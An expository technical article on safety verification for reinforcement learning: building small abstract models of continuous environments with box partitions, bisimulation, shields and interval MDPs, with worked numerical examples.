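# Reducing continuous reinforcement-learning environments to small models with box partitions and approximate bisimulation

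## Markov decision processes, safety requirements and abstract models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. When a wrong action can wreck a vehicle or injure a person, whoever deploys the agent also needs to know how likely the agent is to reach a dangerous state. Probabilistic model checking can compute this probability if the environment has finitely many states and the probabilities of moving between them are known. Physical environments rarely meet these conditions. A robot's position and velocity, for example, are real numbers, so the robot has infinitely many possible states, and no program can check them one by one.

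One remedy is to divide the continuous space into boxes, each a set of states defined by an interval for each coordinate, and then merge boxes from which the agent's prospects are almost the same. This gives a small finite model on which the calculation works. The hard part is showing that a result about the small model also holds for the robot.

### The safety requirement

Such an environment is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Their definition also includes an initial state, a reward for each state and action, and a function that labels states with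 properties such as "safe" or "unsafe". "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that picks the agent's actions. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. Risk here means the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, or of reaching one within a stated number of steps. The safety requirement is an upper limit λ on the risk from the initial state. Ji and Filieri write it as P≤λ [F unsafe], where F stands for "eventually", and apply it to the worst case, so the maximum risk over all policies must not exceed λ.

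Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a ledge. It can be at the start, at the edge, at the goal or in the pit, and only the pit is unsafe. At the start it can drive slowly or fast. At the edge its only action is to try to recover. A run ends at the goal or in the pit.

| State | Action | To start | To edge | To goal | To pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | slow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Start | fast | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
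| Edge | recover | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let x be the risk from the start and y the risk from the edge. The risk is 1 in the pit and 0 at the goal, so y = 0.5x + 0.2. If the robot always drives fast, then x = 0.4y, so x = 0.1 and y = 0.25. If it always drives slowly, then x = 0.1y, and the risk from the start is about 0.021.

With λ = 0.05, the slow policy passes and the fast one fails. The MDP as a whole also fails, because its maximum risk is 0.1. Checking the maximum risk is the right test for an agent that is still learning and may try any action. For an agent whose policy no longer changes, the risk in its own Markov chain is more informative. A shield, which blocks actions that would break the requirement, can also enforce the slow policy.

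### How a model checker solves the equations

In general there is one unknown per state, and each state s contributes one equation:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. Unsafe states get the value 1, and states from which no path leads to an unsafe state get the value 0. The zeros must be set explicitly because a state that only loops back to itself would otherwise satisfy the equation with any value. These are Bellman equations, the same kind that reinforcement learning uses for expected reward. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, that a policy based only on the current state can attain the maximum.

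*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists three standard ways to solve the equations: linear programming, policy iteration (which improves a policy until none is better) and value iteration. Linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) it often performs worse than the alternatives once a model has more than a few thousand states. Most tools therefore use value iteration. It starts with the value 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others, substitutes these values into the right-hand sides of the equations, and repeats with the results.

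For the robot's start state, six rounds give 0, 0.08, 0.08, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.0992. The value after round k is exactly the maximum risk within k steps, so for a requirement with a step limit, the procedure stops after that many rounds. A variant that always uses the newest values reaches 0.0992 in three rounds if it updates the edge before the start. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) describes this variant as faster in practice.

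When computing the risk of *ever* reaching the pit, it is hard to know when to stop. The sequence climbs towards 0.1 from below, and as *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out, the current value does not show how far it still has to climb. With λ = 0.0995, a program that stopped after round six, at 0.0992, would wrongly pass the MDP. Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence downwards from 1. After six rounds the second sequence is at 0.1072, so the true value must lie between 0.0992 and 0.1072. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, popular model checkers lacked this kind of safeguard until around 2014. Value iteration can still need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, though *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that it often beats general-purpose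 linear programming on common verification benchmarks.

Very large models can sometimes be analysed. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of the field's applications, mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states, which was feasible because such protocols are highly regular. Real-valued states pose a different problem, because there would be one unknown for every point in the space, and the sum over next states would become an integral, which rarely has a closed form. Learning the probabilities from experience also fails, since an agent that moves by a random real-valued distance practically never visits the same state twice, so it cannot estimate them by counting how often each transition occurs.

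### Abstract models and the two ways they err

An abstract model groups the states of the original environment, called concrete states, into a finite number of abstract states. It consists of a map φ that assigns each concrete state s to an abstract state φ(s), and transition probabilities between the abstract states. In Ji and Filieri's experiments, the abstract models of two environments with infinitely many concrete states had 41 and 149 abstract states.

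The map from concrete to abstract states does not determine the abstract transition probabilities. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) define the probability of moving from a concrete state s into an abstract state as the sum of P(s, a, s′) over all the concrete states s′ in that group. This sum still depends on s. Suppose the abstract state "edge" covers a strip of floor where the chance of falling declines evenly from 0.35 beside the drop to 0.05 at the far side. A robot that is equally likely to be anywhere on the strip falls 20% of the time, while one that is equally likely to be anywhere in the far half falls 12.5% of the time, so no single probability is right for both. The route a robot took onto the strip may also predict its risk of falling better than the label "edge" does, in which case the abstract process is no longer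 Markov. Starre and colleagues treat this as a special case of a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot tell exactly which state it is in. They warn that treating it as an ordinary MDP can produce policies far from optimal.

The small model can misjudge risk in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the model's risk exceeds the limit λ but the true risk does not, and a missed danger occurs when the true risk exceeds λ but the model's risk does not. A method is sound if, whenever it judges the small model safe, the original environment is also safe. A sound method can therefore raise false alarms but cannot miss a danger. Soundness treats the two errors differently because a false alarm reduces performance somewhat and may be removed by a finer model, while a missed danger may go unnoticed until an accident happens.

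One sound choice is to use the worst fall probability, 0.35, everywhere on the strip of floor. This raises the slow policy's computed risk from 0.021 to about 0.037. The policy still satisfies λ = 0.05, and the verdict "safe" now holds wherever the robot is on the strip. With λ = 0.03, the same model would label the policy unsafe, which would be a false alarm if the robot's position is in fact spread evenly over the strip. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a model that labels every state unsafe is sound. A sound bound should therefore be judged by how close it is to the true risk.

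Ji and Filieri build part of this asymmetry into their abstraction. Every unsafe concrete state that the agent has visited must belong to an unsafe abstract state, while safe states may also be grouped into unsafe abstract states, at a rate capped at 5% in three environments and 15% in a fourth. This protects only the labels of visited states. The method initially treats unexplored regions as safe, and it estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies, which can be too low. In the robot example, suppose the true chance of falling from the edge is 0.2, but ten visits produce one fall, five returns to the start and four arrivals at the goal. The estimate is then 0.1, the computed maximum risk drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and the estimated MDP now meets the requirement. Ten visits produce at most one fall nearly 38% of the time. Such errors are tolerable for Ji and Filieri's purpose,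 which is to find dangerous situations for the agent to practise on, but not for certifying safety.

### Exact bisimulation and the quotient

Some groupings introduce no error at all. Larsen and Skou described them in 1991 with the notion of probabilistic bisimulation, which Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, state for Markov chains with labels. A bisimulation sorts the states into groups such that any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions:

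- s and t have the same label;
- for every group C, the probability of moving from s into C equals the probability of moving from t into C.

For an MDP, the second condition must hold for each action separately. Givan, Dean and Greig's 2003 definition for MDPs with rewards also requires s and t to earn the same reward under each action. A safety analysis can drop this requirement because risk depends only on labels and transitions. Keeping it would separate equally dangerous states whose rewards differ.

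Whether two states belong in the same group depends on the other groups, so an algorithm finds the groups by repeated splitting. It starts with all safe states in one group and all unsafe states in another. Whenever two states in the same group differ in their probability of moving into some group, it separates them, and it stops when no such pair is left. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping that meets the definition without listing every state of the original model.

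Merging each group into a single state produces the quotient, which has exactly the same risk as the original model. This follows by induction on the rounds of value iteration. States with the same label start with the same value. If all members of each group have equal values after some round, they also have equal values after the next, because their equations contain the same probabilities of moving to each group. The values therefore agree in every round and in the limit. In Volk and colleagues' model of a children's board game, bisimulation removes 95% of the 22,469 states. Much of this reduction presumably comes from symmetry, since a position with two apples and one pear left to pick is as good as one with two pears and one apple.

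Exact bisimulation is sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities. Suppose two safe states, A and B, each lead to danger with probability 0.1 and to the goal with probability 0.9. They are bisimilar and can be merged. If B's probability of danger were 0.11, they would not be bisimilar and would have to stay separate. Spork and colleagues stress that even an infinitesimal change can separate states in this way, which makes the quotient larger. Exact bisimulation is therefore close to useless when the probabilities are estimated. Even if the true probability of danger is 0.1 for both A and B, and the agent visits each state 100 times, the observed frequencies of danger will be equal only about one time in ten.

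ε-bisimulation allows the probabilities to differ by at most a tolerance ε, so A and B merge again at ε = 0.01. But the merged state has only one probability of danger, and any value below 0.11 understates the danger of B.

### Three sources of error

Three steps can therefore introduce error into a small model of a continuous environment. Grouping states into boxes treats concrete states with different prospects as the same, like the near and far sides of the strip. Estimating probabilities from data adds sampling error, as with the single fall in ten visits. Merging boxes that are only nearly alike, such as A and B, replaces two different probabilities with one value.

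Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Starre and colleagues describe how, with a fixed amount of data, a coarser grouping distorts the model more but improves the estimates, because each abstract state collects more observations. Sampling noise also makes it hard to tell whether two states differ by less than the tolerance. Ji and Filieri set ε to 0.01 in three of their four environments, and estimating a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 900 independent visits. With fewer visits, a merge at this tolerance may result as much from chance as from similarity between the states.

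How much an error in the transition probabilities affects the risk depends on the model, and the effect can be large. In the board game, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. This turns the model into an interval MDP, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie between two limits. The winning probability under the best policy could then be anything from 0.43 to 0.80.

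General bounds exist for expected reward. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) bounds the error in an agent's estimate of its future reward by the sum of two terms, divided by 1 − γ. One term measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem, and the other measures the error from the abstraction itself. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The risk of ever reaching an unsafe state is not discounted, which amounts to setting γ to 1, because a failure counts in full however late it happens. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a guarantee about that risk needs either a different argument or a limit on the number of steps.

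## Dividing a continuous state space into boxes

The simplest way to divide a continuous space is a uniform grid, which cuts every coordinate into intervals of equal width. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train neural networks on such a grid in *Learning on Abstract Domains*. In their mountain-car example, the state is a position and a velocity, and one box holds all states with a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02. The network receives these two intervals instead of the exact state, so it picks the same action everywhere in the box. Jin and colleagues justify this by assuming that a trained controller would usually act the same way in neighbouring states.

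To find the box of a state, take each coordinate in turn. If the grid starts at oᵢ in coordinate i and its boxes are wᵢ wide, a state with the value sᵢ lies in interval number

pᵢ = ⌊(sᵢ − oᵢ) / wᵢ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, present a tool that computes shields on grids of this kind. Their running example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. They divide velocities from −13 to 13 m/s into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 m into 550, so both widths are 0.02. A ball at 5.23 m that is falling at 3.47 m/s has velocity interval ⌊(−3.47 + 13) / 0.02⌋ = 476 and height interval ⌊5.23 / 0.02⌋ = 261. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so a state on a border belongs to exactly one box.

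A grid also needs outer limits, and a fast ball can exceed them. The tool sends every state outside the limits to one extra abstract state, which the user can label safe or unsafe. Labeling it unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting the ball when it is already too fast. Labeling it safe allows more actions, but then nothing checks what happens to the ball outside the limits.

A grid with k intervals per axis in n dimensions has kⁿ boxes. With 1,000 intervals per axis, it has 10⁶ boxes in two dimensions and 10¹² in four. A model checker solves for one unknown per box, and storing even one byte for each of 10¹² boxes takes a terabyte. Halving the box width multiplies the number of boxes by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four.

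Some coordinates don't affect safety and can be left out. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) leave out two of the four coordinates of the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. The pole's angle and angular velocity alone determine how the pole responds to a push, so a shield that only has to keep the pole upright needs just those two. It is easy to leave out a variable that matters, and Brorholt and colleagues warn in the *Uppaal Coshy* paper that doing so can make the shield unsound.

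Even in two dimensions, most of the boxes in a uniform grid are unnecessary. The grid for the ball has 1,430,000 boxes, counting each combination of velocity and height twice, once for a moving ball and once for a stopped one. After computing the shield, the tool joins neighbouring boxes with the same allowed actions, leaving 2,972 rectangles that allow exactly the same actions as before. Small boxes are needed only where the allowed actions change, but nobody knows where that is before computing the shield. For the ball, starting with a coarser grid gives a shield that forbids more than it needs to, or one in which no action counts as safe.

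### Drawing boxes around discovered danger

Ji and Filieri build the boxes from the agent's experience. The abstract model starts with the whole space labelled safe, and the agent finds out that a state is unsafe only by entering it, which also ends the run. The method then encloses this state in an unsafe box with sides of length at least d, and splits the safe box that contained it. Ji and Filieri set d to 0.01 in their two continuous environments and to 1 in the two discrete ones.

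Cutting a small box out of the middle of a larger one leaves a shape that is not a box. This shape can be divided into four boxes in two dimensions, and into 2n boxes in n dimensions. The first accident in a four-dimensional space can therefore turn one box into nine, far fewer than the 10¹² boxes of the fine grid. After that, the size of the model depends mostly on the extent and shape of the dangerous regions the agent finds.

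One unsafe box per accident would still make the model grow without end. Ji and Filieri therefore look for the smallest set of boxes that meets two conditions:

- every unsafe state visited so far lies in one of the boxes;
- the boxes cover at most a fraction f of the safe states visited so far.

This is a version of the red-blue set cover problem, in which the chosen sets must cover the blue points and should avoid the red ones. Suppose a robot has fallen at four places in a room, with coordinates in metres of (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (8, 8). It has also recorded 40 safe positions, of which twelve lie in the rectangle between (3, 3) and (8, 8) and one lies at (2.2, 2.9). Any box that contains (8, 8) and another fall must contain that rectangle, and so at least 30% of the safe positions. With f = 5%, the boxes may cover at most two safe positions, so (8, 8) needs its own box. A single box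 can hold the other three falls because the only safe position it must include is (2.2, 2.9), so the smallest cover has two boxes. With f = 0, the boxes must exclude that position too, and the smallest cover has three boxes.

Ji and Filieri find the smallest cover with branch and bound, which builds combinations of boxes step by step and abandons a combination as soon as it cannot lead to a smaller cover than the best one found so far. In the example, once the search has found a cover with two boxes, it can drop every two-box combination that leaves a fall uncovered. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of accidents, so it helps that the method refines the existing partition instead of starting over. On the frozen lake, a standard test environment in which the agent crosses slippery ice with holes, they build a first partition from 50 runs. They later add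 boxes for newly found holes and refine the safe boxes next to them.

Repeated splitting can break the space into many small pieces, so Ji and Filieri merge neighbouring boxes that behave almost alike. How much this reduces the number of states depends on the environment's layout. One of their discrete environments shrank from 3,200 states to 30, which they attribute to a layout that boxes fit well. The frozen lake, with its scattered holes, shrank only from 64 states to 50.

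The limit f applies only to safe states that the agent has visited, so a box can extend over unvisited space without counting toward the limit. Ji and Filieri also state the problem in terms of the number of boxes, not their area. After a few accidents, an agent may learn to avoid a region and so collect few safe visits there. The cover can then label much of that region unsafe while the measured error stays below f.

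### What the invariant promises

The first condition on the cover requires every visited unsafe state to lie in an unsafe box. Ji and Filieri call this the safety invariant, and it holds for any values of d and f. Their algorithm updates the boxes at the start of each offline training phase, so a new accident may not enter the model immediately. The invariant also assumes that a state's label never changes. If an obstacle moves, the same robot position can be safe now and unsafe later, so the state must include the obstacle's position.

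A danger can go unobserved for a long time. Suppose the room has a second pit, which the robot falls into in one run out of a thousand. The chance that 1,000 independent runs all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do, the model labels the pit as safe floor, and a model checker leaves it out of the calculated risk. Training can make this worse, because an agent that has learned to avoid the first pit may also stop visiting the area around the second.

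Ji and Filieri prove that the agent will eventually visit every reachable unsafe state, and that the model will then label it unsafe. The proof assumes discrete states and requires the agent to keep trying random actions with a probability that never falls to zero. In a continuous space the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero, but Ji and Filieri note that the minimum side d effectively divides the space into discrete pieces. The theorem's practical weakness is that it doesn't limit how long the agent will take to visit the unsafe states. Ji and Filieri also give a sample-size bound, but it concerns a different error, in which the model labels safe states unsafe.

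The agent discovers danger by having accidents. Putting a box of side d around each unsafe state it finds lets one accident also cover the unsafe states right next to it, but the agent needs at least one more accident to discover a separate unsafe region. This is acceptable in a simulator, or for a robot that can survive a fall, but much harder to accept if a single failure is a disaster.

### Shapes that boxes fit badly

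Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. Suppose a ledge runs diagonally across a square room with sides of 10 m, and everything beyond it is unsafe. A grid of width w has 10/w boxes along the ledge, each of them half safe. If all of these count as unsafe, the model loses 5w square metres of safe floor. With w = 1 m, this is 10% of the safe half of the room. With w = 0.1 m it is 1%, but now 100 boxes line the ledge instead of 10. In four dimensions, the number of boxes along a boundary grows with the cube of 1/w, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many boxes, even if the boxes away from the boundary stay large.

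Boxes can also mislabel narrow safe gaps as unsafe. If two pits are 0.3 m apart and d is 0.5 m, the boxes around the pits may cover the strip between them. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the strip can stay mislabelled even after the agent has crossed it safely. If the best route runs along the strip, their training makes the agent less likely to take it but never forbids it. A large d can also conflict with a small f. When many safe visits surround an unsafe spot much smaller than d, every box that is large enough may cover too many of them.

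These limits qualify another of Ji and Filieri's results, that the share of safe states labelled unsafe can eventually be pushed below any chosen bound. This cannot hold in general if d is fixed, because more data does not make a box narrower than d. Besides more data, the agent would need a smaller d, and it would need more and more boxes for slanted or curved boundaries.

Other shapes fit some boundaries better than boxes do, but their geometry is more complicated. An octagon, in the sense used in program analysis, can also have sides at 45 degrees to any two axes, so a single octagon would fit the diagonal ledge exactly. In n dimensions, a box has 2n limits and an octagon can have up to 2n², which in four dimensions is 32 instead of 8. A polyhedron can have flat sides at any angle, but some operations on polyhedra need a list of all corners, and even a cube in 20 dimensions has more than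 a million. More flexible shapes also generally take more data to determine.

Ji and Filieri's formulation allows all of these shapes, but they chose boxes because boxes gave a convenient balance between computation and accuracy in preliminary experiments. Jin and colleagues likewise chose intervals for simplicity and efficiency. According to Ji and Filieri, neither boxes nor other flat-sided shapes can exactly reproduce the unsafe regions in their Mars rover environment, so using other flat-sided shapes would still have left some error.

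### Changing the coordinates

One can also change the coordinates in which the boxes are drawn, rather than their shape. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) studied this for shields. Their shield must exclude every action that could ever lead to danger, however unlikely, which is a stricter requirement than a limit λ on the risk. They first mark every box that touches an unsafe state. They then repeatedly mark any box in which no single action is guaranteed to lead from every state to an unmarked box, until no more boxes qualify.

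An ordinary grid can mark every box unsafe even when the system has many safe states. Suppose a point circles the origin at a constant distance, turning by 1.2 radians per step, and there is a disc-shaped obstacle in the centre. A point that starts outside the disc never hits it. Brorholt and colleagues lay a grid of width 1 over the square from −2 to 2, which gives 16 boxes. Boxes that touch the disc are unsafe from the start. Any box containing a state that moves into an unsafe box is then marked unsafe too, and after a few repetitions all 16 boxes are marked, even though every state outside the disc is safe. A finer grid might avoid this, but it would have more boxes.

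Polar coordinates, which describe a point by its angle and its distance r from the origin, avoid this problem. The edge of the disc and the path of the point both become straight lines of constant r, parallel to the angle axis. The point therefore stays in its row of boxes, and no box outside the obstacle becomes unsafe.

To compute where a box leads in the new coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues map it back to the original space, apply the dynamics, and map the result forward again. They prove that a shield computed this way is also a shield for the original system. The agent can keep its original coordinates and convert its current state only when it consults the shield. They tested three models:

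| Model | New coordinates | Boxes before | Boxes after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | mechanical energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | angle, angular velocity minus a fitted curve | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields before and after look similar, so the ratios are approximate. Still, the 800-fold reduction for the ball is hard to attribute to that choice.

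Changing coordinates helps so much for the ball because its mechanical energy stays constant while it is in the air. Using energy and height instead of energy and velocity makes every box unsafe, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant quantity, so they ran the marking procedure for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the remaining region, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. This worked, but it saved little on a grid that was already small.

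The proof assumes that the computation finds every box that a given box can lead to. The experiments don't meet this assumption, because Brorholt and colleagues simulate only a sample of states from each box and may miss a rare outcome. They accept this because, for the ball in its original coordinates, an analysis with guaranteed coverage took 41 hours, while sampling took 19 minutes. *Uppaal Coshy* also relies on sampling. In its evaluation, a trained player under the shield never dropped the ball in 10,000 runs, which puts the risk below about 0.05% at 99% confidence. This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the risk is zero.

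Ji and Filieri's construction would also work in transformed coordinates, since it only needs a list of points and their labels. But choosing the coordinates is difficult, because knowing that energy is constant takes some physics, and their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment.

### Partitions that adapt during learning

Several recent methods refine their partitions automatically, and they differ mostly in what makes them split a region. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that splits a region once the agent has chosen it often enough. The agent prefers regions with high estimated reward, so the partition becomes finer there. The method assumes that the best achievable reward changes only gradually from one point to the next. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) uses a quadtree, which repeatedly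 divides squares into four smaller ones. Refinement starts near the goal and spreads outwards. The final partitions had 34 regions for a space of 256 states and 232 for one of 1,024.

*Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) splits regions that score high on a measure of heterogeneity. One version halves the interval of every variable. Another groups the region's visited states by similarity, so the new regions can fit the shape of the data and need not be boxes.

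Partitions of this kind work well for maximizing reward, but they can be too coarse for a safety analysis. A pit far from the goal may sit in one large region that is never split because the agent rarely enters it. A safety analysis needs finer detail around the pit, even if the agent would get no reward there.

Two methods from 2026 do focus on safety, but they require the system's dynamics to be known. *S^3* (Peper, Gast et al., 2026) fixes the number of intervals on each axis and uses an optimiser to choose their widths. Each interval has an adjustable weight, which a formula turns into a positive share of the axis. If the shares are in the ratio 1:1:2 on an axis of length 8, the intervals are 2, 2 and 4 wide. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce an estimate of how far the abstract model's behaviour strays from the real system's. For any choice of widths, the model includes every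 transition allowed by a linear approximation of the dynamics plus its largest possible error. It therefore remains sound throughout the optimisation, provided that the dynamics are known, deterministic and smooth enough to bound that error. One drawback is that the intervals run across the whole space, so narrow intervals around a pit also produce narrow boxes far from it.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, keep the partition fixed and change the controller's actions. Their controllers take one fixed action in each box. An algorithm tracks the set of reachable states, splitting it along the borders of the boxes so that a single action applies to each piece. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm looks for a different action there, and if none helps, it goes back a step and tries again. Only the boxes involved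 get new actions. The method also checks the states that the system passes through between two decisions, whereas the circling-point example above checks safety only at the end of each step. A certified controller is safe under the true dynamics for the stated number of steps, or without limit if the set of reachable states stops growing, but a controller that fails the check may also be safe.

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can use neither method directly. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update a shield while the agent learns, but only the estimated transition probabilities change. The finite set of states and the list of possible transitions must be known from the start, so a continuous state space must already be divided into boxes.

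Even when the dynamics are known, finer boxes do not guarantee an accurate answer, because accuracy also depends on how the model represents the probabilities of moving between boxes. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) study systems with random disturbances. They prove that the error bound shrinks to zero as an algorithm keeps refining a set-valued MDP abstraction, but they find no such guarantee for interval MDPs.

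## Assigning transition probabilities to the boxes

A partition fixes the states of the small model but not the probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities are hard to choose because the concrete states in one box usually have different probabilities of moving to a given box.

Consider a robot on a line. Each step moves it to the right by 1 plus a random error drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Positions of 9 and above are unsafe. From position x, the robot lands somewhere between x + 0.5 and x + 1.5. If x is between 7.5 and 8.5, the part of this range beyond 9 has length x − 7.5, so the probability of reaching an unsafe position in one step is also x − 7.5. If x is below 7.5, this probability is 0.

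In the box from 7 to 8, the one-step danger is therefore 0 throughout the left half and rises to 0.5 at the right end. If the robot visits all parts of the box equally often, the average is 0.125.

### How the average depends on the policy

A robot rarely visits all parts of a box equally often. If it steps into the box from position 6, it can get no further than 7.5, so its next step is safe. From 6.5, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the box, and the average danger of the next step is 0.125. From 7, it can land only in the right half of the box, where the average is 0.25.

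The measured probability depends on the policy, because the policy affects where the robot is in the box. Suppose the robot can also back up, and its policy is to do so whenever it is beyond 7.5. It then drives forward only from the left half of the box, from which it never enters danger, so the measured probability of entering danger by driving forward is 0. An agent that relies on this estimate may start driving forward everywhere in the box, including at 7.9, where the probability is 0.4.

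The boxed process is also no longer Markov. Suppose the robot always drives forward, is now in the box from 7 to 8, and one step ago was equally likely to be anywhere in its previous box. If that was the box from 5 to 6, the danger of the next step is 0. If it was the box from 6 to 7, the danger is 1/9, and if the robot was already in the box from 7 to 8, it is 1/3. A small model uses the single value 0.125 regardless of this history. It can therefore assign positive probability to impossible events. With uniform visits, the robot stays in the box with probability 0.125, so the model gives a probability of about 1.6% to staying twice in a row. This cannot happen, because two steps move the robot at least 1 to the right, which takes it out of the box.

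### Observed frequencies

The simplest remedy is to count. If the agent took action a in box B on N occasions and landed in box C on n of them, the estimate is n/N. Ji and Filieri fill their abstract models this way. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that these frequencies estimate as a weighted average:

T(B, a, C) = Σ ω(s, a) · P(s, a, C)

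The sum runs over the concrete states s in B, P(s, a, C) is the probability of moving from s into C, and ω(s, a) is the share of the samples that started in s. More data brings the estimate closer to this average, but the average changes when the policy changes.

Averaging transition probabilities can give the wrong risk over several steps, even when the average is known exactly. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a small MDP in which the maximum probability of reaching a target state is 0.6, achieved by playing action a and then action b. Merging two of the states and averaging their probabilities lowers the maximum to 0.5. Merging a third state with them raises it to 1, because the agent can then play b repeatedly until it succeeds. If the target state is unsafe and the limit λ is 0.55, the first merged model appears safe although the original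 MDP exceeds the limit. The example has no sampling error, so collecting more data would not help.

Frequencies also don't support a guarantee because nothing in the model records how far the true probabilities may lie from the estimates.

### Limits computed from known dynamics

An interval MDP, with its lower and upper limits, avoids having to pick one probability for a whole box. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, define the limits as the smallest and largest values of P(s, a, C) over all states s in the box. For the robot on the line, they are:

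| From | To 6–7 | To 7–8 | To 8–9 | To danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

A model checker then computes the worst case over all probabilities that lie within these limits and add up to 1. The probabilities may differ each time the robot enters a box. Allowing this keeps the worst case valid without the Markov property, because the robot's true probabilities are always among the permitted ones, wherever it is in the box and however it got there.

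Finding the worst case takes little extra computation. In each round of value iteration, the program first gives every next box its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability to the box with the highest risk until that box reaches its upper limit, then to the box with the second-highest risk, and so on. For example, the program can bound the risk of entering danger within two steps when starting in the box from 6 to 7. After one step, the highest possible remaining risks are 0 in the same box, 0.5 in the box from 7 to 8 and 1 in the box from 8 to 9. The lower limits assign a probability of 0.5 to the box from 7 to 8 and none to the others. The remaining 0.5 goes to the box from 8 to 9, so the bound is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75.

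The true risk is never above 0.5, so the bound is sound but loose. A robot that starts just below 7 is equally likely to land anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5. But the interval MDP allows it to be at the most dangerous point of whichever box it lands in. With boxes 0.25 wide, the bound would fall to 0.625.

Computing such limits is harder when a neural network picks the actions. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify networks that pick one fixed action in each state. They assume that the effect of each action is known exactly, and that chance enters only through faults with known probabilities. In their experiments, the controller mistakenly executes an action twice with probability 0.2. The method has four steps:

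1. Start with a box of possible initial states and split it until the network picks the same action everywhere in each piece. To check a piece, the program computes bounds on the network's output, and if the bounds leave the action undecided, it cuts the piece in half.
2. For each piece and each possible fault, use interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains every state the system can reach in one step.
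3. Repeat this for the new boxes, up to the chosen number of steps. Stop early at any box that contains an unsafe state, and count the whole box as unsafe.
4. Solve the resulting MDP for its maximum risk, treating the choice among the pieces of a box as if it were a choice of action.

Because step 4 covers the worst position in each box, the result is an upper bound on the true risk from every state in the initial box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the program splits the initial box and repeats the analysis.

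Bacci and Parker applied the method to a pendulum and a cart-pole, each with a network of three layers of 64 units, and could look seven steps ahead. The pendulum's model had up to about 160,000 states, and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart-pole's model had up to about 75,000. The run times were roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole.

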